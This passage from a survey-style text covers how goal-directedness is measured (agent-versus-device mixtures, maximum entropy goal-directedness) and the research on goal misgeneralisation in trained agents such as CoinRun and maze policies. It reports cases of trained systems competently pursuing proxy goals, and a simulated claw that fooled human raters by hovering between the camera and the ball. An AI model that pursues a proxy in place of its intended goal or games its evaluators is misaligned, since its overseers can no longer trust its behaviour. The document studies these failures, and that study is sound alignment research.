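If the list of candidates is short, they can all have equal weight. For an unlimited list, Orseau and colleagues suggest a weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a candidate that takes ℓ bits to describe, which favours simple rules and simple goals. A falling stone is classified as a device, because Newton's laws predict its path directly, whereas the goal of reaching the ground would not explain the curve of that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its descriptions as a device and as an agent are about the same length. A neural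 network that plays Go at a high level is classified as an agent, even if it only reacts to the board and never searches ahead, because the goal of winning is much shorter to describe than the huge list of numbers that makes up the network.

Weighting by length puts a fixed limit on the evidence for an agent, however long the observer watches, because one possible device is a general planning program with a goal written into it. This device behaves exactly like an agent, and the planning program adds only a fixed number of bits to its length. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time as well, which would lower the weight of a planning device. But the agents in the other mixture would not be penalised for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose lowering the weight of each goal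 from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). This seems a reasonable patch, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the way devices and goals are weighted.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could react only to its own last move and to whatever was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than 100 million to 1. When it went straight to a balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by about 900 to 1. For a clumsy 66-step route to a balloon 36 steps away, the calculation favoured an agent more strongly, by about 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. When the triangle followed the walls, the rule "turn right when facing a wall" explained its path far better than any of the four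 goals, though it might look as if the triangle wanted to avoid the walls.

On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device mixture explained this path much better than the agent mixture when each agent had to keep one goal throughout, but much worse when agents could occasionally change goals. The result therefore depended on what the observer counted as an agent.

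### A reflex that predicts just as well

This method cannot tell from any number of ordinary levels whether the mouse has the reflex "turn right 9 times in 10" or the goal "right end" with ε = 0.1, because each turn at the usual fork is equally likely under both.

The calculation still produces an answer, but the answer depends on which goals and reflexes the observer lists. Suppose the observer considers two goals, "cheese" and "right end", and four reflexes: turn right, turn left, turn towards the cheese and turn away from it. The observer assumes that a mouse with any one of these would follow it 9 times in 10. After many levels, with the cheese sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, only "right end" and "turn right" remain plausible. "Right end" started with half the weight in the mixture of goals, and "turn right" with a quarter of the weight in the mixture of reflexes, so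 the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of an agent. If the observer adds the goals "left end" and "no cheese", "right end" also starts with a quarter, and the odds become even, although the mouse's behaviour is the same.

A level with a detour helps distinguish the goal from the reflex. When the mouse has to step left around a wall to reach the right end, that step has a probability of 0.9 if the mouse is an agent pursuing the goal and 0.1 if it is a device following the reflex. If the odds were 2 to 1 in favour of an agent, one left step raises them to 18 to 1, and one right step changes them to 4.5 to 1 in favour of a device.

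An observer who prefers the reflex can amend it to "turn right, unless a wall is in the way". But other layouts may require more amendments, and each one makes the reflex longer and lowers its prior weight. The goal covers the new layouts without amendment, which is a much better reason to believe in it than its success at the original fork. Langosco and colleagues later used the comparison between agents and devices to define a kind of failure in trained systems.

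Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that blocks a pipe may be exactly the right size to stop the water, but only by accident. They also note that a goal cannot shorten the description of a system with only a few possible behaviours, such as one that makes a single choice between two options. They instead ask what the system would do if its actions had different effects. An agent that could learn about the change would adapt its policy, whereas the rock would not adapt to a wider pipe.

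By this standard, a thermostat is not an agent, since it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most trained policies, which stop changing after training. If the cheese had always been on the left, training would have produced a mouse that turned left, so the agent here is the training process, and it pursues cheese. The finished mouse could qualify only if it worked out its route afresh in each level. For example, if someone swapped the effects of its two turns and the mouse learned of the change, it would switch turns if it searches for the right-hand end, but not if it follows a stored instruction.

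### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues argue that Kenton and colleagues' test can give different answers for the same system, depending on which parts of the model the observer labels as mechanisms. The test also gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott and colleagues instead propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much a reward improves predictions of the agent's actions over random guessing.

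To compute it for a reward U, the observer considers the soft-optimal policy π_β for every rationality parameter β and keeps the one that best predicts the agent's policy π:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/k))].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, k is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over the situations the agent itself encounters. The result is in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

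MacDermott and colleagues' mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. With the best β, the model predicts this probability, so the average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats, while a mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69.

The mouse that turns right 9 times in 10 has the following scores.

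| Position of the cheese | "Right end" | "Cheese" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| On either side equally often | 0.37 | 0 |
| Always on the left | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When the cheese is on either side equally often, the mouse turns towards it half the time. Any β other than 0 then predicts the mouse's turns less well than guessing, so "cheese" scores 0. "Right end" scores 0.37, but this doesn't show that the mouse is acting on more than habit. MEG compares a goal only with random choice, so a mouse that follows a stored instruction gets the same score as one that searches.

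MacDermott and colleagues prove three propositions about the measure. First, multiplying a reward by a nonzero number or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged, because a change in β can compensate. Second, the score lies between 0 and the sum of ln k over all the decisions. It cannot be negative, because β = 0 is always available and amounts to guessing, and it cannot exceed the maximum, because no prediction is better than one that is certain and correct. A random policy scores 0, and a policy that is the only optimal one for the reward scores the maximum. Third, an agent scores 0 for any reward that its actions cannot affect, because every policy then earns the same return and the most random of those policies chooses every action at random.

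A further theorem shows that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, the agent's score for the step, under the best choice of reward, is at least as high as its score for the outcome. In training, the mouse's turn affects whether it gets cheese only through the end of the maze it reaches. Any evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese is therefore at least as good evidence that it is pursuing an end of the maze.

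### Computing the score

If the reward is known, the algorithm adjusts β until the soft-optimal policy earns the same return as the agent:

new β = old β + α × (agent's return − return of π_β),

where α sets the size of the step. For the mouse and "right end", β can start at 0, where the model turns right half the time and earns 0.5. The mouse earns 0.9, so with α = 1 the first step moves β to 0.4. The model then turns right about 60% of the time, and the next step moves β to about 0.7. The steps shrink as β approaches ln 9, where the model also earns 0.9. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the algorithm cannot settle on the wrong value. For a perfect agent β grows without limit, but the score still approaches a finite value.

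If the reward is unknown, the observer chooses a class of rewards, such as all those a certain neural network can represent, and adjusts the network's parameters along with β. Each step raises the reward of situations the agent visits more often than the model predicts and lowers the reward of those it visits less often. This search can get stuck on a reward that isn't the best in the class, so it yields only a lower bound on the score.

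The class of rewards must not be too broad. If a reward can depend on the actions themselves, every policy that always takes the same action in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some reward is highest for exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the reward depend only on states. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a simpler definition, under which a policy is goal-directed if it looks close to optimal for many sparse rewards, which are given in only a few situations.

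MacDermott and colleagues ran two experiments in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff squares between them, while a wind sometimes pushes it upwards. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering a cliff square and −1 for entering any other square.

One experiment replaced a share ε of an optimal policy's moves with random ones. At ε = 0.1, the policy scored 2.4 nats for the true reward and 26.1 for the highest-scoring reward the algorithm could find. At ε = 0.5, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at ε = 0.9 both were close to 0. Scores should fall as moves become more random, but the score for the true reward was already much the lower of the two at ε = 0.1, when the policy was still pursuing the true reward apart from occasional slips. Those slips probably sent it over the cliff more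 often than a soft-optimal policy with a high β would allow, so only a low β fitted. A low score for the training reward therefore doesn't prove that an agent is pursuing a different objective, because the agent may only be making mistakes that a soft-optimal policy would rarely make.

The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The table gives the scores of optimal policies.

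| Squares in the goal | True reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score in the middle column generally falls, though it rises again at four squares. MacDermott and colleagues say this general fall is because more policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The last column stays high because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts their behaviour better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search found a reward that scored lower than the true one, which shows why the search gives only lower bounds.

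### Seeking and avoiding

When the cheese is always on the left, the mouse that turns right scores 0.37 for "cheese", although it misses the cheese nine times in ten. MEG allows β to be negative, so it treats reliable avoidance like reliable pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither is likely to be an accident. For those who disagree, they suggest making the score negative if the agent earns less than a random policy would. The mouse earns 0.1 and a random policy would earn 0.5, so the mouse's score for "cheese" would become −0.37.

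The fix gives the score the same sign as the best β. The algorithm starts at β = 0 and moves up if the agent earns more than a random policy, or down if it earns less. Accuracy has a single peak, which must lie in that direction. The score doesn't jump at the boundary, because an agent that earns exactly what a random policy earns scores 0. Multiplying a reward by a negative number now reverses the sign of the score, which is an improvement because a reward and its negative represent opposite preferences.

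The signed score is clearly better for comparing an agent with its training reward, because a designer needs to know whether a mouse finds cheese or avoids it. Using it makes no difference when the reward is unknown and the class contains the negative of every reward, because the search can select "no cheese", which scores +0.37. When the cheese is always on the left, "no cheese" and "right end" still tie. The signed score also cannot detect false beliefs. A mouse that wants cheese but always believes the cheese is on the right would score −0.37 for "cheese".

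### Is goal-directedness relative to the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals have no fixed level of detail. A mouse that goes after a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, may want to eat it now or only to have it, and may or may not go after it in another maze. Adding a condition to any goal gives a second goal, and the same behaviour may fit both. For example, the goals "right end" and "right end of a maze that contains cheese" have the same score in every level so far.

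Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases where MEG gives odd results. In a maze without cheese, every policy scores 0 for "cheese", so a mouse searching for it gets the same score as one wandering about. If two mice in a maze each watch the other before deciding where to go, an outside observer can't identify either one's best policy without first working out what the other will do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system.

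In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue for a similar view more generally. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". To dismiss that goal as meaningless, an observer must commit to a principle that does not come from the thermostat's behaviour. Abel and colleagues call the set of such commitments a reference frame.

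Much of this is correct, and MacDermott and colleagues concede a good part of it. They warn that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables, and they treat it as a measure of the evidence those variables provide. A score of 0 in a maze without cheese means the maze offers no evidence, and a mouse that wants cheese could well score 0 there.

But a measurement can depend on an observer's choices without being a matter of taste. Once an observer has fixed the candidate rewards, the levels and the behaviour model, the mouse's turns determine the scores. If the cheese is on either side equally often, "cheese" cannot score more than 0 for anyone who makes those choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this reply briefly, arguing that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Dennett had already rejected the choice between an inner fact and a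 mere interpretation, holding that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" that only someone using the predictive strategy can discern. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames.

The problem of grain also looks less serious when the aim is prediction. Two goals that differ only in grain can still predict different behaviour, as "right end" and "right end of a maze that contains cheese" do when someone removes the cheese. If two goals predicted the same behaviour in every possible situation, choosing between them would only be a choice of words. Nobody can test every refinement, so an observer should describe a goal only as finely as the tests support.

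This reply doesn't justify the idea that a system has a single amount of goal-directedness regardless of which goals one considers. It also doesn't guarantee that a goal will keep predicting behaviour in new kinds of situations. That would require a reason to think that whatever produced the past behaviour will still be operating. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools if people state the assumptions behind them. They would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, which would also be a good way to find situations where rival goals predict different behaviour.

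### Language models with a stated goal

When someone gives a language model a task, the instruction names the candidate goal, so part of the difficulty disappears. Another takes its place, since a model may fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what its own abilities would allow:

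GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

R_actual is the model's average return, R_random is the return from random actions, and R_able is the return the model would get by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, 0 means it does no better than random, and a negative score means it does worse. For the goal "cheese", R_random is 0.5. If the mouse cannot avoid its one wrong turn in ten, R_able is 0.9, and the mouse scores 1 in training and −1 when the cheese is on the left.

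In one of the tasks, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but the instrument was unreliable. Everitt and colleagues separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate how high a tower it could build. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that were current in early 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully, and every model measured each block fewer times when estimating height was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once.

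The scores depended on more than skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. But if a model is also careless on the small tasks, R_able will be too low and its score too high.

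Everitt and colleagues tested only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They point out that training may also have taught a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measurement. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursued the stated goal weakly or that it effectively pursued a different one.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs that a model was drawn to something other than its assigned goal. They asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in grids written as text. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with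 progress in games.

They also checked whether wrong moves came from wrong beliefs by training a small network to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct in the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but had misjudged where things were. The evidence is limited, though, because the reconstructed grid matched the model's moves less well overall. About 82.5% of all moves were optimal in the reconstructed grid, compared with about 87% in the real one.

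## Pursuing the wrong goal competently

An agent can lose reward in a new situation because it no longer acts competently, or because it competently pursues a different goal. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues defined it formally by adding a condition about reward to the earlier comparison between agents and devices.

### The definition

A policy π undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in a test environment that differs from the training environment,

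1. its reward is low, and
2. p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), on average over the trajectories τ that π produces.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The two probabilities come from the agent mixture and the device mixture, so the second clause means goals predict the policy's behaviour better than reflexes do. If both clauses hold, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each candidate reward, and the most likely candidates describe the policy's behavioural objective.

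The reward in the first clause is the training reward, but the definition does not specify how low it must be. If the cheese is on either side equally often, the mouse finds it 50% of the time, compared with 90% in training. That is a large drop, but a level without the mouse would yield no cheese. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theoretical work often compares agents only with the best possible result, which cannot distinguish disappointing outcomes from harmful ones. They count performance as detrimental only if it is worse than what would have happened without the agent, so the mouse's performance is not detrimental by their definition.

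At the usual fork, the second clause doesn't settle the mouse's case either, because the answer depends on which goals and reflexes the observer lists. The level with a detour is more informative, since a mouse that steps left around the wall to reach the right end has misgeneralised its goal, while one that runs into the wall has only kept a habit.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralisation but not sufficient:

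- Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions, and no competence survives the change of environment.
- Some proxy must correlate with the training reward during training and come apart from it in the test. The agent scored well in training, so whatever it pursues must have gone along with the reward there.

The mouse's training clearly meets the second condition, but it may not meet the first, since every level was a single turn at the same fork. The conditions are not sufficient, because an agent whose training meets both could still learn to pursue the training reward. They are also easy to meet, because most real tasks require varied training and contain many proxies. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm.

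### Incompetence and badly written rewards

An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about much worse states. The usual remedies may also make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one predicting what its actions will do and the other scoring the results. Improving the predictions normally makes the agent more competent in new situations, but if the scores are systematically wrong, it also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. For example, when the cheese is on the left, a mouse that seeks the right end and gets there 9 times in 10 still finds the cheese in 1 level out of 10, but only in 1 out of 100 if better predictions get it to the right end 99 times in 100.

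A badly specified reward causes a different failure. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball, but learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the people giving the feedback. The claw earned a high training reward for behaviour its designers did not want. An agent that misgeneralises its goal earns a low training reward in new situations, so scoring its behaviour there with the original reward function should tell the two failures apart.

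The distinction is less firm than this test suggests. If the programmer had mistakenly rewarded reaching the right end, the mouse would have turned out the same. But turning right when the cheese was on the left would then earn a high reward, so the fault would lie in the specification.

### A test on scripted paths

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They generated four kinds of path using rules they wrote rather than trained agents, and calculated how well each mixture predicted the paths. In the table, smaller numbers in the middle columns mean better predictions.

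| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training: takes the shortest route to a fixed goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation: the goal moves, but the path leads to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: moves at random from an unfamiliar start, unless it meets the one route it knows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: takes the shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

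The calculation favours a device by about 14 to 1 for the capability failure and strongly favours an agent for the other three. It does not distinguish the misgeneralising path from the robust one, so the clause about reward is needed for that.

The test was easy. The devices were as limited as those in the earlier triangle test, so none could detect its position on the grid. A table that stored the right move for every square would produce the same path to the old goal, and the formula would classify it as an agent. The result shows that the formula can distinguish purposeful travel from wandering, but not that it can detect a goal inside a network.

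### The first trained agents

In the same paper, Langosco and colleagues reported the first experiments designed to produce goal misgeneralisation in trained networks. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically, and trained most of their agents on 100,000 levels each. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Incompetence doesn't explain this, since the agent still dealt with the obstacles, and the researchers counted runs in which it died or got stuck separately. They also had to decide between "move right" and "move to the wall", so they made the end wall passable. The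 agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, which counts against the wall as its goal. (The part of the network that estimates value favoured the wall, a mismatch that belongs with the evidence from inside the network.)

An agent running right will hit some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible, and their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random among rightward moves. They attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and showed it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent can evidently collect the coin in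 most levels without pursuing it, so the score alone is weak evidence of its goal.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. This fits the idea that the original training had given the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

The maze agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Every maze was newly generated, so it could not have been following a memorised route. Langosco and colleagues then trained further agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer guaranteed reaching the cheese.

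These experiments did not rule out a mixture of goals, and later work found one. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a 5 × 5 block at the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would, so the choice was not simply random.

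"Corner-seeking" is too simple a description of this agent, because cheese also attracts it. Mini and colleagues found that cheese closer in a straight line attracted the agent more, even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. This is hard to explain with a single discounted reward that values both cheese and the corner, since discounting depends on the number of steps rather than straight-line distance. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it.

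In a second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Both objects were placed at random, so a preference for a particular location cannot explain the choice. The result doesn't show whether the agent was drawn to yellow or avoided red. Whether the choice was a mistake depends on what the designers meant to reward, because a yellow line in training fits "yellow things" as well as "lines".

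In the last game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed the ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Collecting keys only to open chests would not explain this, because half the keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the run trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The behavior would fit nearly as well with a false belief that another key always makes it possible to open another chest, which was true in training.

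The paper does not calculate the two mixtures for any of its agents. Doing so would require a prior over all the rewards an agent might have, which is hard to choose, and a prediction of how an agent with each reward would behave. One way to get that prediction is to train a new agent on each reward. The paper's agents each took about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor, so comparing 1,000 rewards this way would take about 30,000 hours of processor time. The paper also acknowledges that systems of several interacting agents do not fit neatly into a division between agents and devices.

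The objectives they name are therefore hypotheses that fit the behaviour. They say that other objectives might fit it too, and that showing a plausible proxy exists is enough for their purposes. That seems right for the claim that competent agents can pursue the wrong goal. Predicting what the agents would do in a third environment takes more than a plausible proxy, as the maze agent's mixed behaviour shows.

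### Definitions that ask for different things

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds a requirement that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. A mouse that cannot see the cheese and competently finds its way to the right-hand end of the maze could meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, because it loses reward while pursuing an end of the maze. It would not meet the stricter definition, because it could not reliably have reached the cheese without seeing it.

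The extra requirement makes the diagnosis more useful, since an agent that already has the skills may need little retraining. The CoinRun agent seems to have been in this position. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and used its observations to construct two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level. A person could then pick the correct one. After 100,000 more steps of training on that reward, compared with 200 million steps in the original training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, with no help from a person, got the coin in 65.42%.

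Armstrong and colleagues also give a definition that doesn't use devices. An agent misgeneralises if some other reward R′ satisfies two conditions. In training, the agent behaves roughly as a maximiser of either R′ or the training reward would. In the test, it still behaves like a maximiser of R′, but a maximiser of the training reward would behave differently. This definition is easier to check, but it doesn't distinguish a goal from a habit, so a mouse with a stored instruction to turn right satisfies it at the usual fork.

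*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) again requires the agent to stay capable on the new distribution while pursuing the wrong goal. In its example, a program is trained on labels that are always right to judge whether computer code is correct. The program might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what a human engineer would say about it. Both strategies score perfectly in training, but they give different answers on code written to fool the engineer.

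### Training on the levels where the agent loses most

If a few levels with moved coins can correct an agent, a training method could look for such levels and use them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this by measuring regret:

regret of π in a level = best possible return in the level − return of π in the level.

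A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a training reward more than C below the best possible in that level. Returns run from 0 to 1. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the training reward. A share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and a larger share β is distinguishing among the levels the agent meets later.

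Ordinary training maximises the average return, but in practice it only gets within some margin ε of the best. The first theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε, training may end with a policy that is perfect for the proxy and later falls more than βC short of the best training reward. Such a policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the margin. For example, if the cheese is on the left in 1 training level in 100, a mouse that always turns right finds 99% of the cheese. Training with a margin of 0.01 can stop there, and if the cheese is later always on the left, the mouse finds none.

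Minimax regret training instead minimizes a policy's worst-case regret, meaning its largest regret on any level. An adversary choosing levels for the mouse that always turns right would put the cheese on the left every time, where the regret is 1. The second theorem shows that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns within ε of the best possible training reward on any later mix of levels. This follows because a policy that can see which level it is in could be optimal in all of them, so the minimum worst-case regret is 0. If ε is 0.01, the mouse has to find the cheese at least 99 times in 100, whichever side it is on.

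The guarantee assumes that training succeeds, that the adversary can choose every kind of level the agent will meet later, and that the reward is correct even in rare levels. The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy outside a maze, since designers are least likely to have thought about unusual cases.

Regret matters here because choosing the levels with the lowest return does not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the adversary mostly chose mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most of the training mixes, about 80% of its stored levels were impossible, and the agents failed even in ordinary mazes. An impossible level has a regret of 0 because no policy could do better, so an adversary that selects for high regret avoids it.

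Their experiments used three small grid games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training, then tested the agents on levels that were almost all distinguishing. With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key games misgeneralised until that share reached about 10%. In the dish game 1% was enough, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun does not apply to every game.

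The simpler of the two regret-based methods stores the levels with the highest regret and trains on them again. The other also edits them to make similar levels. In the corner game, both prevented misgeneralisation when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The editing method prevented it in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000, but only when a separate program calculated the best possible return exactly.

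Without that program, the methods had to estimate the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there. In the key game, this made the editing method do worse than ordinary training. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, and the estimates misled the adversary. The methods also need a source of distinguishing levels. When the initial training levels included none, the editing method worked only if its edits could create them.

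A low score on distinguishing levels could mean that an agent had become incompetent, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two checks. They first looked at non-distinguishing levels, where the agents scored well, except for key-game agents that had never trained on such levels. They then rescored the distinguishing levels by the proxy, giving 1 for reaching the corner or the dish, and found that the proxy score was high where the training reward was low. They could not define a clean proxy for the key game, so they counted the keys an agent carried, because keys beyond the third were useless in levels with three chests. These checks are good evidence against incompetence, but they do not compare the proxy with a reflex as an explanation of the behaviour, so they support the definition without devices better than the original one.

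Longer training helped only a little. In the dish game, with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, agents under ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. With rarer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training reduced misgeneralisation less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

In the dish game, robustness also depended on how the agent's input marked the objects, as well as on the share of distinguishing levels. The input normally marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When it marked each of them once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels, and extra copies of the dish made it much less so. The theorems don't cover such biases, since they show only which goals training could produce. Predicting which goal it will produce requires a closer look at how agents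 learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to make this prediction from an agent's training history.

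## How training produces an objective other than its own

An agent with poor sight, a short life or a mistaken picture of the world can often earn more training reward by pursuing something other than what its training rewards. Suppose the mouse sees the cheese on the correct side only 70% of the time, and the cheese is on the right in 95% of the training levels. Leaving random errors aside, a mouse that goes wherever it seems to see cheese finds it in 70% of levels, while one that ignores the cheese and always goes to the right end finds it in 95%. If training keeps whichever mouse finds more cheese, it keeps the one that always goes right, even though that mouse isn't pursuing cheese.

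A cleverer mouse could do just as well while still pursuing cheese. It would know that the cheese is usually on the right, so if it seemed to see cheese on the left, it would put the odds at 8 to 1 that its eyes were wrong and turn right anyway. The goal "right end" makes up for the duller mouse's failure to reason this way, but only while the cheese stays mostly on the right. If the cheese later appears on each side equally often, the mouse that heads for the right end finds it in 50% of levels, while the one that trusts its eyes still finds it in 70%.

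### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a general form. A designer has a measure of success F, which they call fitness by analogy with evolution. The designer doesn't set the agent's behaviour directly, but gives it an internal reward r, from which it learns for as long as it lives. The optimal reward is

r\* = arg max over r of E[F(h)],

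where h is the history of the agent's life when it learns from r, and E averages over chance and over the environments the agent might find itself in. The designer could always choose F itself as the internal reward, so the optimal reward can't do worse than F. Singh and colleagues looked for cases where it does better.

In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experiment tested 3,240 internal rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, about 0.04 on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents did not eat often enough.

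A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, reported an agent that did worse pursuing the designer's measure than moving at random. A simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm, which it could see only when standing on it. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird planned its route with a model built from experience. The model treated the bird's current observation as a full description of the situation, so it did not include where the bird had just looked, and it kept predicting worms where the bird had found them before.

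| Internal reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly actions not tried recently, plus a little for eating | 408.7 |

With a reward for eating only, the bird usually got stuck. The best reward weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. It measured the novelty of an action as 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same state. Repeating an action at once scored 0, and repeating it after ten steps scored 0.9. The novelty term kept the bird moving between corridors, even though its model of the worms was as bad as before. Potential-based shaping could not have had this effect, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the bird's faulty model was leading it to the wrong policy.

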